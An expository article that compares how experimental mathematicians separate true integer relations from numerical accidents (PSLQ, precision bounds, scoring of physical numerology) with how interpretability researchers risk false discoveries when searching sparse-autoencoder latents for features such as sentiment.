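# High-precision search in mathematics and false discoveries in the search for neural network features and circuits

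## What are these searches looking for, and what is a false find?

In experimental mathematics, people use computation to find patterns and then look for proofs. In mechanistic interpretability, a part of AI research, people try to work out how a neural network arrives at its outputs by studying the numbers it computes. Both fields rely on computer searches through a very large number of candidates for the few that fit. A candidate is a formula in mathematics, while in interpretability it is usually a pattern in the network's internal numbers that seems to stand for something, such as the mood of a sentence. Searches this large nearly always return something, so the hard part is deciding whether the find is real.

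### Integer relations

The golden ratio, $\varphi$, is 1.6180339887… and its square is 2.6180339887…. The digits after the decimal point agree, and they go on agreeing for ever, because $\varphi^2 = \varphi + 1$. Another way to write this is

$$1\cdot 1 + 1\cdot\varphi - 1\cdot\varphi^2 = 0,$$

which is an integer relation between the three numbers 1, $\varphi$ and $\varphi^2$. In general, as Bailey and Borwein (2020) define it in *PSLQ*, an integer relation between real numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is a set of whole numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$, not all zero, with $a_1x_1 + \dots + a_nx_n = 0$. (If all the weights could be zero, every set of numbers would have a relation.) The problem is old. Euclid gave a method for two numbers around 300 BC, as the mathematician David Bailey told NERSC, an American supercomputing centre.

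Mathematicians use such searches to recognise numbers. Someone who has computed an unfamiliar constant $\alpha$ can look for a relation between 1, $\alpha$, $\alpha^2$ and so on. The weights, if there are any, are the coefficients of a polynomial that has $\alpha$ as a root; for the golden ratio the polynomial is $x^2 - x - 1$. Or they can set $\alpha$ beside familiar constants such as $\pi$ and $\log 2$ and look for a formula that connects them. The best-known success dates from 1996, when a search with PSLQ, the most widely used algorithm for the purpose, turned up

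$$\pi = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \frac{1}{16^k}\left(\frac{4}{8k+1} - \frac{2}{8k+4} - \frac{1}{8k+5} - \frac{1}{8k+6}\right).$$

The search found the weights 4, −2, −1 and −1, which relate $\pi$ to four infinite sums. The resulting formula can be used to compute binary digits of $\pi$ starting at any position without computing the earlier ones. Mathematicians had assumed that no such shortcut existed.

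A computer holds only finitely many digits, so a search can show that a weighted sum is extremely close to zero, but only a proof can show that it is exactly zero. Mathematicians later proved many of the relations that Bailey and Borwein list, but one on their list, a formula for a five-fold integral from physics, was still written with a question mark over its equals sign in 2020.

### Activations, features and latents

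A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for each token. The numbers are called activations, and the list is called an activation vector.

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) uses short film reviews built from the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it", followed by a conclusion for the model to complete. The adjective and the verb are either both favourable (incredible, enjoyed) or both unfavourable (horrible, hated). A model that continues with "great" in the first case and "terrible" in the second must carry information about the reviewer's opinion from the early words to the last one. The search is for where and in what form the model carries that information.

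Researchers call a property of this kind a feature, meaning something about the input that the network represents. They suppose that the network usually represents a feature as a direction in the space of activation vectors. A simple way to find a sentiment direction is to average the activation vectors over the favourable reviews and subtract the average over the unfavourable ones. Projecting a new activation vector onto that direction gives a single number, which should be high for praise and low for complaint. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) concede in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by about thirty researchers, that nobody has a satisfactory formal definition of a feature.

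Most features do not have a neuron (one entry of the vector) to themselves, and a typical neuron in a language model responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, two features that share one number. For example, praise for the acting might add 1 to the number and a mention of a sequel might subtract 1. A value of 1 then means the first, −1 the second, and 0 neither. The scheme fails only when both occur together and cancel. If each appears independently in one text in a hundred, both appear in one text in ten thousand, which may be an acceptable error rate for storing two features in the space of one. So superposition works when features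 are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train to undo this packing. It rewrites each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions $d_j$ from a large dictionary, each with a strength $z_j$ that is zero for nearly all of them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the standard training objective, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, as

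$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1\right], \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_j z_j d_j$$

This formula leaves out a constant offset in the sum. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the strengths, which penalizes every direction the SAE switches on, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Some newer designs drop the second term and instead allow a fixed number of directions at a time.

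Each entry of the dictionary is called a latent. A latent is only a candidate feature, because the training objective doesn't reward a direction for having a meaning or for being used by the network. Researchers hope that latents will turn out to be features if a few of them at a time can describe the activations accurately.

Korznikov and colleagues use a dictionary of 73,728 latents for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google whose activation vectors have 2,304 entries. To find latents that track sentiment, a researcher could run a thousand labelled film reviews through the model, compute how much stronger each latent is on favourable reviews than on unfavourable ones, rank the latents by that difference, and look at the top of the ranking. The search size, the number of candidates that the search could have reported, is then 73,728, or about $10^{4.9}$. It would be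 1.9 million with a dictionary of that size for each of the model's 26 layers.

### What people do with a candidate

There are several standard ways to examine a latent or a direction, and they answer different questions.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off the activations. To detect sentiment, it might convert a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries into a probability that a review is favourable. Training requires labelled examples, so a probe can find only properties that somebody has thought to look for. A successful probe shows that the information is in the activations, but Sharkey and colleagues stress that it does not show that the network uses it.

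The automated interpretability score measures whether a latent has a describable meaning. In the version of Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, the first step is to record when the latent is active over ten million tokens of text. A language model then sees 40 short excerpts in which it is active and writes a description, "praise in reviews" for example. A scoring model gets the description together with other excerpts and has to predict where the latent is active. It can do this at several levels of detail:

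- in simulation, it predicts the strength at every token, and the score is the correlation with the true strengths
- in detection, it only decides whether the latent is active anywhere in the excerpt
- in fuzzing, it sees excerpts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, use a simple form of detection that tests each unit on ten excerpts that activate it and ten that don't, so guessing scores 0.5. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of describing a million latents at only 200 dollars. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses AI agents to propose, refine and rank explanations of latents.

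Ablation and steering are interventions. To ablate a direction $d$ of length 1, the experimenter removes it from the activation vector, replacing $x$ by $x - (x\cdot d)\,d$, and runs the rest of the network. This sets the component along $d$ to zero, though it is also common to set it to an average value. If $d$ carries the reviewer's opinion to the output, the model should now be worse at choosing between "great" and "terrible". To steer, the experimenter adds a multiple of $d$ and checks whether a positive review becomes negative.

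Researchers who report a circuit make a larger claim, that a subset of the network's components and the connections between them together carry out a task. In Tigges and colleagues' account of the film reviews, some components pick up the opinion from the adjective and the verb, some collect it at the word "movie", and others read it from all these places to produce the final word. The usual check is to ablate everything outside the circuit and see whether the behaviour remains, then to ablate the circuit and see whether the behaviour breaks down.

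### Null hypotheses, p-values and the false discovery rate

If a latent is more active on favourable reviews in the sample, the difference might be due to luck. The null hypothesis is the assumption that there is nothing to find, here that the latent's activity has no connection with the reviewer's opinion. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis, and every other assumption behind the calculation, were true.

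A researcher can get a p-value by shuffling labels. *A mutual information measure of phase-amplitude coupling using gamma generalized linear models*, a paper on brain signals, describes the general method, which applies directly here. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels "favourable" and "unfavourable" among the reviews, measures the latent's gap again, and repeats. If 30 of 10,000 shuffles give a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value is about 0.003. The researcher can also scramble the network instead of the labels, making a null network in which the mechanism of interest no longer exists, for example because the weights are random. Feature searches often return plausible finds in null networks too.

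The calculation of a p-value assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so a p-value of 0.003 does not mean that the hypothesis has a 0.3 per cent chance of being true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain this in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. They also point out that a p-value depends on assumptions about how people conducted the analysis, including that nobody picked the result for its small p-value. A search breaks that assumption by design, since the latent at the top of a ranking of 73,728 is there because its result was extreme.

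The arithmetic is unkind. With the customary threshold of 0.05, about 5 per cent of latents with no connection to sentiment will pass. Imagine that 400 of the 73,728 latents really track sentiment and that all 400 pass. So will about 3,670 of the others, and nine finds in ten will be false. The false discovery rate, or FDR, is the expected value of this share:

$$\text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{false finds}}{\text{all finds}}\right],$$

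where the fraction counts as zero if there are no finds. The p-value concerns one candidate at a time, while the FDR describes the whole list that a search returns, which is closer to what a reader of that list wants to know.

### Three ways to be wrong

A chance match is a candidate that fits only because there were so many candidates. If 1,024 people each predict ten coin tosses, on average one of them will get all ten right, but that person is no more likely than anyone else to succeed next time. Similarly, $5\pi$ and $6\varphi^2$ are both 15.708 to three decimal places, which looks like an integer relation between $\pi$ and the square of the golden ratio. They differ at the fourth decimal place, where the values are 15.7080 and 15.7082. No exact relation of this kind can exist, because $\pi$ is not a root of any polynomial with whole-number coefficients. A latent that happened to be stronger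 on the favourable reviews in one sample is also a chance match, and testing it on a fresh batch of reviews will usually show this.

Fresh data help much less when a false find isn't due to luck. *Storks Deliver Babies (p = 0.008)* (Matthews, 2000) showed that European countries with more storks have higher birth rates. The correlation is highly significant, so luck is a poor explanation. A common cause, such as land area, is a better one, since large countries have room for more storks and more parents. In a systematic near-match like this, the candidate fits closely for a definite reason, but the claim made about it is false. Suppose that people who like a film use more exclamation marks. A latent that responds to exclamation marks will then separate good reviews from bad ones, in this sample and the next, and could be mistaken for one that detects sentiment. Collecting more reviews will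 only make the p-value smaller. A well-chosen case, such as an angry review full of exclamation marks, would reveal the mistake.

The last kind of false find is a real pattern that the network does not use. It has no counterpart in the search for formulas, where a relation that holds exactly is true. A speedometer needle follows the speed of the car, but holding the needle still does not slow the car down. Similarly, a latent may track sentiment correctly on every review anyone tries, with or without exclamation marks, while the later layers get the sentiment from somewhere else. Shi and colleagues distinguish six strengths of claim about a feature. The weakest is that the activations carry some information about it. The second is that a given type of decoder can read it accurately, the third is that the direction itself is the right one, and the fourth is that the network still behaves normally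 when a reconstruction replaces its activations. Only the fifth concerns use. It is that intervening on the feature changes the network's behaviour, and does so by the proposed route. The sixth is that the explanation also predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to.

Whether such a latent is a false find therefore depends on what someone claims about it. A person who only wants to sort film reviews can use it, provided it keeps working on new ones. It is a false find if the claim is that the model uses it to decide between "great" and "terrible".

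## How does integer-relation search tell a true relation from an accident?

To test a suspected relation between numbers, a researcher can recompute them with more digits. The fraction 355/113 is an old approximation to $\pi$, correct to six decimal places, so $355 - 113\pi$ is nearly zero and looks like an integer relation between 1 and $\pi$. By comparison, $6\zeta(2) - \pi^2 = 0$ is a true relation, which Euler proved in the eighteenth century. Here $\zeta(2)$ is the infinite sum $1 + 1/2^2 + 1/3^2 + \dots$, and $\zeta(3)$, $\zeta(4)$ and so on are the same sum with cubes, fourth powers and higher powers. The table gives the value of each expression after rounding its constants.

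| Decimals kept | $355 - 113\pi$ | $6\zeta(2) - \pi^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $-8 \times 10^{-4}$ | $-2 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 8 | $3.06 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 12 | $3.014 \times 10^{-5}$ | $-1 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| 16 | $3.014 \times 10^{-5}$ | $-2 \times 10^{-16}$ |

At four decimals, the true and false relations are hard to tell apart. With more digits, the error in the false relation stays at $3.014 \times 10^{-5}$, the value of $355 - 113\pi$. The true relation leaves only rounding error, which keeps shrinking as digits are added. This test requires numbers that can be computed to any desired precision, which rules out most measured quantities.

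### How many digits are enough?

The more candidates a search covers, the more digits a match needs to be good evidence of a true relation. A search over five constants of about size one, with integer weights from −1000 to 1000, covers $2001^5$, or about $3.2 \times 10^{16}$, candidates. Their sums are typically around a thousand, positive or negative. If the sums behave like random numbers with that spread, each has a chance of about $6 \times 10^{-16}$ of lying within $10^{-12}$ of zero. The search should then produce about 20 accidental matches, or ten distinct ones, since reversing all the signs of a relation doesn't make a new one. A match to 12 decimal places is therefore no evidence of a true relation. The expected number of accidental matches within $10^{-50}$ of zero is about $10^{-37}$, so a match to 50 places is very strong evidence.

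The assumption of randomness is a heuristic, and some false identities that hold to many digits violate it. But near misses of roughly this size must exist whatever the constants are. If all five constants lie between 0 and 1, integer weights from 0 to 1000 give $1001^5$ combinations, slightly more than $10^{15}$, and all their sums lie between 0 and 5000. Dividing that range into $10^{15}$ equal intervals makes each one $5 \times 10^{-12}$ wide. There are more combinations than intervals, so two combinations must have sums in the same interval. Subtracting one from the other gives weights between −1000 and 1000 and a sum within $5 \times 10^{-12}$ of zero.

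The same counting gives a general rule. With $n$ constants and weights of up to $d$ digits there are roughly $10^{nd}$ combinations. Their sums spread over a range of about $10^d$, so the closest accident should be about $10^{d-nd}$ from zero. Now suppose that the constants are correct to $D$ digits. The weights magnify the rounding errors, and the sum is uncertain by about $10^{d-D}$. This uncertainty is smaller than the closest accident only if

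$$D > nd.$$

So a search for a relation between $n$ numbers, with weights of up to $d$ digits, needs at least $n$ times $d$ digits of precision. In the example, that minimum is 15 digits. At exactly 15 digits, the rounding error in the sum is about $10^{-12}$, and a true relation would be indistinguishable from the ten or so accidents within that error. *Parallel Integer Relation Detection* (Bailey and Broadhurst, 2001) describes the rule as a consequence of information theory, and reports that PSLQ usually succeeds with only a few per cent more digits than this minimum.

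### How PSLQ searches

Trying every combination is out of the question for all but the shortest relations. PSLQ, which the mathematician and sculptor Helaman Ferguson developed in 1991, builds good combinations out of less good ones. Euclid's method for two numbers works on the same idea and is easier to follow. Starting from $\pi$ and 1, it repeatedly subtracts as many copies of the smaller number as will fit into the larger:

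- $\pi - 3 = 0.14159$
- $1 - 7 \times 0.14159 = 0.00885$, which is $22 - 7\pi$
- $0.14159 - 15 \times 0.00885 = 0.00882$, which is $106\pi - 333$
- $0.00885 - 0.00882 = 0.00003$, which is $355 - 113\pi$.

Every remainder is a whole-number combination of the two starting numbers. If an exact relation existed, the remainder would eventually be zero. No such relation exists for $\pi$ and 1, so the procedure continues forever, producing smaller remainders with larger weights.

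With three or more numbers, it is no longer obvious which number to subtract from which. Euler, Jacobi and Poincaré, among others, tried to extend Euclid's method, but it was not until 1977 that Ferguson and Rodney Forcade produced the first algorithm that could either recover a relation or set limits on its size. PSLQ is a later, better algorithm. Its name refers to a partial sum of squares and to the LQ factorization, which splits a matrix into a triangular part and a rotation.

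The input is a vector $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ of high-precision numbers. The algorithm keeps a working vector $y$, which starts as $x$ scaled to length 1, and a square integer matrix $B$, which starts as the identity. Apart from the scaling, $y = xB$ throughout the run, so each entry of $y$ is an integer combination of the inputs, with its weights in the matching column of $B$. The algorithm uses a second matrix, $H$, to choose its next step. $H$ has $n$ rows and $n-1$ columns of real numbers, with zeros above the diagonal, and describes the directions perpendicular to $x$. The weights of any relation form a vector in one of these directions, because $a_1x_1 + \dots + a_nx_n = 0$ means that $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ is perpendicular to $x$.

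One round, in the version that Bailey and Broadhurst give, goes as follows:

1. Multiply the size of each diagonal entry $H_{ii}$ by $\gamma^i$, where $\gamma$ is a fixed number above $\sqrt{4/3}$, and pick the position $m$ where the result is largest.
2. Swap entries $m$ and $m+1$ of $y$, and swap the corresponding rows of $H$ and columns of $B$.
3. The swap may put a non-zero number above the diagonal of $H$. Remove it with a rotation.
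4. Subtract whole-number multiples of the rows of $H$ from one another so that the entries below the diagonal become small, and make the matching changes to $y$ and $B$. This is the counterpart of Euclid's subtraction.
5. Compute $M = 1/\max_j |H_{jj}|$. No relation can be shorter than $M$.
6. Stop if the smallest entry of $y$ has fallen below a preset threshold, in which case the matching column of $B$ is the relation. Stop as well if the whole numbers have grown too large for the available digits.

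The length in step 5 is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The reason for the bound is that a whole number other than zero cannot be smaller than 1. Let $m$ be any relation, and let $A$ be the inverse of $B$, which also consists of whole numbers. In the coordinates that $H$ uses, $m$ becomes a vector $v$ of the same length, with $Hv = Am$. The entries of $Am$ are whole numbers and not all zero. Because $H$ has only zeros above its diagonal, the first non-zero entry of $v$, say $v_j$, produces the entry $H_{jj}v_j$ in $Hv$. That product is a non-zero whole number, so its size is at least 1, and

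$$|m| = |v| \ge |v_j| \ge \frac{1}{|H_{jj}|} \ge M.$$

As the rounds go on, the diagonal entries shrink and the bound rises. A search that finds no relation therefore still shows that any relation must have weights larger than a stated size. Bailey and Broadhurst describe a case where such a bound was useful. The constants $\zeta(2)$, $\zeta(3)$ and $\zeta(4)$ equal 3, 5/2 and 36/17 times three similar infinite series, which suggested that $\zeta(5)$ might be a simple multiple of the next such series. The search showed that if the ratio of $\zeta(5)$ to that series is a root of any polynomial of degree 25 or less with whole-number coefficients, the norm of those coefficients exceeds $2 \times 10^{37}$. Mathematicians then looked for formulas with several terms and found them.

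### The sudden drop

Until PSLQ finds a relation, every entry of $y$ comes from an integer combination that is close to zero only by accident. These entries shrink slowly and roughly together, with the largest and smallest usually within two or three orders of magnitude of each other. When a combination is a true relation, its entry should be exactly zero, but because a computer has finite precision, the entry instead drops to the limit of that precision in a single step.

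McPhedran and Bailey (2023), in *New results for Euler sums*, follow one run in detail. They were looking for a formula for

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{H(k)}{k^3(k+1)^6}, \qquad H(k) = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k,$$

in terms of $\zeta(2)$, $\zeta(3)$ and similar constants, with 400 digits. (This $H(k)$ has nothing to do with the matrix $H$.) Over 310 rounds the smallest entry of $y$ crept down from about $10^{-3}$ to about $10^{-65}$. At round 311 it fell to $10^{-405}$, and the program returned a relation between 11 numbers with no weight above 108.

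The size of the fall, here 340 orders of magnitude, measures confidence in the relation. It counts the digits to which the relation holds beyond those that the search needed to find it. If the relation were an accident, each extra digit would have had about one chance in ten of being right. Bailey and Borwein say that a fall of 20 or more orders of magnitude almost always indicates a real relation. *The two-level multipair PSLQ algorithm* (Bailey, 2024) describes a stricter program, which by default rejects any relation for which the entries of $y$ span fewer than 30 orders of magnitude at the moment of detection.

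People usually run more than one search, and each one adds to the total search size, but a million searches use up only six digits. McPhedran and Bailey found formulas for all 960 sums of their type up to a certain complexity, and for 54 more complicated ones. The span was above 63 orders of magnitude in every case and above 300 in most. To guard against copying errors, they also had a separate program read the printed formulas and compare the two sides to 200 digits.

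Beit-Halachmi and Kaminer (2024), in *The Ramanujan Library*, use a different measure, built directly on the counting argument. They let PSLQ run until it has used up the available precision, so that it nearly always returns something, and then ask whether the result is surprising. For a relation that holds to $b$ binary digits, with $n$ weights of $b_1, \dots, b_n$ binary digits each, they compute

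$$\text{RoI} = \frac{b}{n + b_1 + \dots + b_n},$$

where RoI stands for "return on investment". The denominator is the number of binary digits needed to write the relation down, including the signs. A value near 1 means that the search has got out only as much agreement as it put in, which is what an accident looks like. The weights 355 and 113 take up 9 and 7 binary digits, 18 with their signs, and $355 - 113\pi$ is zero to only 15, which gives 0.83. The 11-term relation above scores more than 20.

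Beit-Halachmi and Kaminer chose a cutoff of 2 because it comfortably separated real relations from accidents in their experiments. Their search returned 118 relations between constants, 75 of them new as far as they know. The ratio is an imperfect guide when precision is low. For example, a relation that takes 20 binary digits to write down passes the test if it holds to 40. The surplus is then only 20 binary digits, so the chance of an accidental match is about one in a million, and a search through millions of sets of constants could produce one. To catch false positives, they retest the relations over time with more digits.

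Running the search again with more digits can expose an accidental relation, because its weights tend to change. *Machine Learning Post-Minkowskian Integrals* (2022), a paper on integrals from gravitational physics, uses this check. For the hardest part of its worked example, the weights from PSLQ stopped changing once the input had 11 digits. An exact calculation then agreed with them to 150 digits.

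None of these checks depends on PSLQ. The main alternative is LLL, which Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published in 1982 for factoring polynomials. It looks for short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. To find integer relations, the user sets up the grid so that a short vector corresponds to small weights that give a sum close to zero. According to a comparison that Bailey and Borwein cite, PSLQ reliably finds a relation from nearly the minimum precision upwards, while LLL sometimes finds it at one precision and misses it at a slightly higher one. Tuned versions of PSLQ were also considerably faster than typical versions of LLL. Beit-Halachmi and Kaminer repeated their cutoff experiment with LLL to show that their measure is not specific to one algorithm.

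### From the formula for π to 50,000 digits

The 1996 formula for $\pi$ required very little precision. Weights from −4 to 4 on its five numbers allow only $9^5 = 59,049$ combinations, so a dozen digits would have been more than enough to rule out an accidental match. The harder part was thinking to include the four infinite sums in the list.

Longer relations need far more digits. One early example comes from the logistic map, the rule $x_{k+1} = r x_k(1 - x_k)$, which is a standard model of how regular behaviour turns chaotic. For small $r$ the sequence settles to a single value. As $r$ grows it alternates between two values, then four, then eight. The change from four to eight happens at $r = B_3 = 3.54409035955\ldots$. A predecessor of PSLQ, applied to the 13 numbers $1, B_3, B_3^2, \dots, B_3^{12}$, showed that $B_3$ is a root of

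$$t^{12} - 12t^{11} + 48t^{10} - 40t^9 - 193t^8 + 392t^7 + 44t^6 + 8t^5 - 977t^4 - 604t^3 + 2108t^2 + 4913.$$

The largest coefficient has four digits, so the rule asks for at least 52.

The next change, from eight values to sixteen, happens at $B_4 = 3.564407266095\ldots$, and its polynomial is enormously larger. Partly conjectural reasoning had suggested that $\alpha = -B_4(B_4 - 2)$ might be a root of a polynomial of degree 120. David Broadhurst, a physicist, tested this by running PSLQ on the 121 powers of $\alpha$ from $\alpha^0$ to $\alpha^{120}$. He had computed the input to more than 10,000 digits and ran the search with 9,500. The relation appeared at round 56,666. Its coefficients descend steadily from $257^{30}$, a number of 73 digits, to 1. Nothing in the search favoured such a regular pattern, which makes an accident still less believable. (The constant term for $B_3$ is a pure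 power too, since $4913 = 17^3$.)

The integral $E_5$ was difficult for another reason, because its digits were hard to compute. It belongs to a family of integrals from the Ising model, a simplified model of magnetism. Bailey, Borwein and Richard Crandall first reduced it to a very complicated three-dimensional integral, then evaluated that to 250 digits on 1,024 processors. PSLQ returned a formula that combines products and powers of $\pi$, $\log 2$, $\zeta(3)$ and one other constant. Bailey and Borwein put the agreement at least 180 orders of magnitude beyond the level of chance.

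That figure is about what the counting rule predicts. Once fractions are cleared, the formula relates 12 numbers with weights of up to five digits, so the search needed about 60 digits and had about 190 to spare. The next table allows the same comparison for other runs. For the relation in its last row, which connects 125 constants all built from the number 1.17628…, Bailey and Broadhurst used 50,000-digit arithmetic and 44 hours on 32 processors.

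| Relation | Numbers ($n$) | Digits in largest weight ($d$) | $n \times d$ | Digits used | Digits to spare | Orders of magnitude beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum from McPhedran and Bailey | 11 | 3 | 33 | 400 | 367 | 340 |
| $E_5$ | 12 | 5 | 60 | 250 | 190 | 180 |
| $B_4$ | 121 | 73 | 8,833 | 9,500 | 667 | 540 |
| 125 constants | 125 | 292 | 36,500 | 50,000 | 13,500 | 13,354 |

The last two columns stay close even though the problems differ enormously in size. The rule is crude because it treats every weight as if it were as long as the longest, but it predicts fairly well, before anyone runs the search, how convincing a find will be.

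A large drop doesn't explain why a relation holds, so mathematicians still look for a proof. Sometimes the digits suggest what to prove. In *Integrals of the Ising class*, Bailey, Borwein and Crandall (2006) guessed the limit of a related family of integrals from its digits, then proved the guess was right. Kotsireas and Karamanos (2004) derived the polynomial for $B_4$ exactly in *Exact Computation of the Bifurcation Point B4 of the Logistic Map*. They used Gröbner bases, a systematic way of eliminating unknowns from polynomial equations.

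The formula for $E_5$, which Bailey and Borwein printed with a question mark, has also been settled. Panzer (2014), in *Algorithms for the symbolic integration of hyperlogarithms with applications to Feynman integrals*, wrote a program that computes such integrals exactly, one variable at a time. At each stage it rewrites the integrand in terms of hyperlogarithms, functions that generalize the logarithm, then finds an exact antiderivative and takes the limits at the two ends. In about two seconds on a desktop processor, the program confirmed the formula that PSLQ had found.

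## How can a match to many digits still be false?

The formula that the digits of $E_5$ suggested was true, but matching digits can mislead in two ways. A search can cover so many formulas that some are bound to fit the few available digits by chance. Two numbers can also agree to hundreds or even billions of digits for a definite reason and still not be equal.

### Too many formulas for too few digits

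In 1951 F. Lenz pointed out that the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's matches $6\pi^5$. The expression equals 1836.1181, which was within the measurement error of the time. Lenz offered no reason for the match.

How likely is such a match by luck? Amir, Lemeshko and Tokieda (2016), in *Surprises in numerical expressions of physical constants*, count every expression that combines three constants with two operations. They allow 14 constants (the whole numbers 1 to 9, $\pi$, $e$, Euler's constant $\gamma$, the golden ratio and its reciprocal) and seven operations (addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, powers, roots and logarithms). Lenz's formula takes $\pi$ to the power 5 and multiplies by 6. The search size is

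$$14^3 \times 7^2 = 134{,}456 \approx 10^{5.1}.$$

Although there are only 90,000 five-digit numbers, few of them have a formula, because most of the expressions have small values. Only about 2,000 of the values lie between 1,000 and 10,000, where Lenz's number is. The chance that some expression matches a random number like 1836.1 in all five digits is 1.2 per cent. For a three-digit number such as 18.3, the chance is about 86 per cent.

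Amir and colleagues conclude that Lenz's formula should surprise us at least mildly. But they already knew the formula when they drew up their list of constants, and the result depends heavily on that list. When they add constants named after mathematicians, the chance of a match rises from 1.2 to 42 per cent. The calculation also covers only one physical constant. Someone who tried the original list on a hundred unrelated constants of similar size would have a 70 per cent chance of at least one match. Lenz did not report how many constants or formulas he had tried.

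Better measurements have since shown that Lenz's formula is wrong. The ratio is 1836.15267245, with an uncertainty of 0.00000075, and the formula is off by about 46,000 times that uncertainty. As with $355 - 113\pi$, the difference did not shrink as more digits became known.

Amir and colleagues set another match beside it, which looks no better on paper. A perfectly black body at absolute temperature $T$ radiates a power of $\sigma T^4$ per unit of area, where

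$$\sigma = 40.802624638\ldots \times \frac{k^4}{h^3c^2}$$

and $k$, $h$ and $c$ are Boltzmann's constant, Planck's constant and the speed of light. The number in front agrees with $2\pi^5/15$ to seven figures. This expression needs four constants and three operations, and 15 isn't on the list. A search wide enough to include it would cover $15^4 \times 7^3$ expressions, about 17 million, so seven matching figures are hardly better evidence than Lenz's five. Yet this match is exact. Planck's theory gives the energy radiated at each frequency, and adding it up over all frequencies produces the factor

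$$2\pi\int_0^\infty \frac{x^3}{e^x-1}\,dx = 2\pi \cdot 6 \cdot \zeta(4) = 2\pi\cdot 6\cdot\frac{\pi^4}{90} = \frac{2\pi^5}{15}.$$

### Scoring a coincidence

Most formulas of this sort have no theory to explain them when they are proposed, but people still have to judge them. *A Quantal Hypothesis for Hadrons and the Judging of Physical Numerology*, by the statistician I. J. Good, proposes a score for doing so. Good uses "numerology" to mean unexplained formulas for physical constants. He doesn't intend it as an insult, since Kepler's third law also began as an unexplained formula.

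The score is the number of correct digits minus the complexity of the formula. Good defines complexity as $-\log_{10}$ of the probability of arriving at that expression before seeing the data. To estimate it, he ranks numbers and operations from the most natural to the least, guided partly by how often they occur in two physics articles, and gives rank $r$ the probability

$$\frac{2}{(r+1)(r+2)}.$$

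In Lenz's formula, 6 has rank 6, taking a power has rank 7, $\pi$ has rank 9 and 5 has rank 13. Their probabilities are 1/28, 1/36, 1/55 and 1/105. Good then makes three corrections:

- a factor of 2, because the product can be written in either order
- a factor of 1/8, because each of the three numbers could have appeared as its reciprocal
- a factor of 3,672, twice the mass ratio, because the formula only has to compete with others of roughly the right size.

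Together these make 918, and

$$\frac{1}{28}\cdot\frac{1}{36}\cdot\frac{1}{55}\cdot\frac{1}{105}\cdot 918 \approx 10^{-3.8}.$$

The complexity is therefore 3.8. The formula is correct to one part in 50,000, or 4.7 digits, which leaves a score of 0.9. Good thinks it was better than an even bet when Lenz proposed it. He scores six other formulas for the same ratio, and all six scores are negative.

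His full calculation also includes a penalty for disagreement with experiment, $0.217(s^2-1)$, where $s$ is the size of the disagreement in standard errors. The penalty didn't matter in 1951, but with the measurements that Good had, $s$ was about 900 and the penalty about 176,000, which ruled out the formula being exact.

Good says repeatedly that his probabilities are subjective. If another judge doubled the ranks of 5, 6 and $\pi$, the complexity would rise by 1.6 and Lenz's score would fall to −0.7. Good put the prior probability of his own formula about the neutron and proton masses between 1 in 12,000 and 1 in 600, and he invited readers to supply their own figures. A disagreement of this size matters when the surplus is less than one digit, but it would not affect the verdict on a PSLQ relation with 300 digits to spare.

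### Near misses with a reason

Good also warns against discarding a formula just because it isn't exact. In 1815 William Prout suggested, incorrectly, that all atomic weights are multiples of the weight of hydrogen. But in a table from 1960, 27 of 49 atomic weights lie within 0.1 of a whole number, when about ten would be expected by chance. This near-match is systematic, because atomic nuclei consist of protons and neutrons, which have nearly the same mass.

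Pure mathematics has them too. One of Good's examples is

$$e^{\pi\sqrt{67}/3} = 5280.0000089\ldots,$$

which is very nearly the number of feet in a mile. The mile is a coincidence. The closeness to a whole number isn't, because it follows from a theorem in number theory.

Borwein and Borwein (1992), in *Strange Series and High Precision Fraud*, present twelve formulas, all correct to at least 30 digits, and invite the reader to pick out the five that are exact. Two of the twelve use $a(n)$, the number of odd digits that $n$ has in odd places, counting from the right:

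$$\sum_{n=1}^\infty \frac{a(2^n)}{2^n} = \frac{1}{99}, \qquad\qquad \sum_{n=1}^\infty \frac{a(n)}{10^n} \approx \frac{10}{99}.$$

The formula for 1/99 is exact, but the one for 10/99 holds to only 99 digits. For $n$ below 100, $a(n)$ depends only on the units digit of $n$, so it is 1 when $n$ is odd and 0 when $n$ is even. If this pattern continued forever, the sum would be exactly 10/99, but it breaks at $n = 100$, where the hundreds digit starts to affect $a(n)$.

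A more deceptive example is correct to 267 digits:

$$\sum_{n=1}^\infty \frac{\lfloor n\tanh\pi\rfloor}{10^n} \approx \frac{1}{81}.$$

Here $\lfloor x\rfloor$ means $x$ rounded down to a whole number, and $\tanh\pi$ is 0.99627…. The multiples of $\tanh\pi$ are 0.996, 1.993, 2.989 and so on, which round down to 0, 1, 2 and so on. If $\lfloor n\tanh\pi\rfloor$ were always $n-1$, the sum would be

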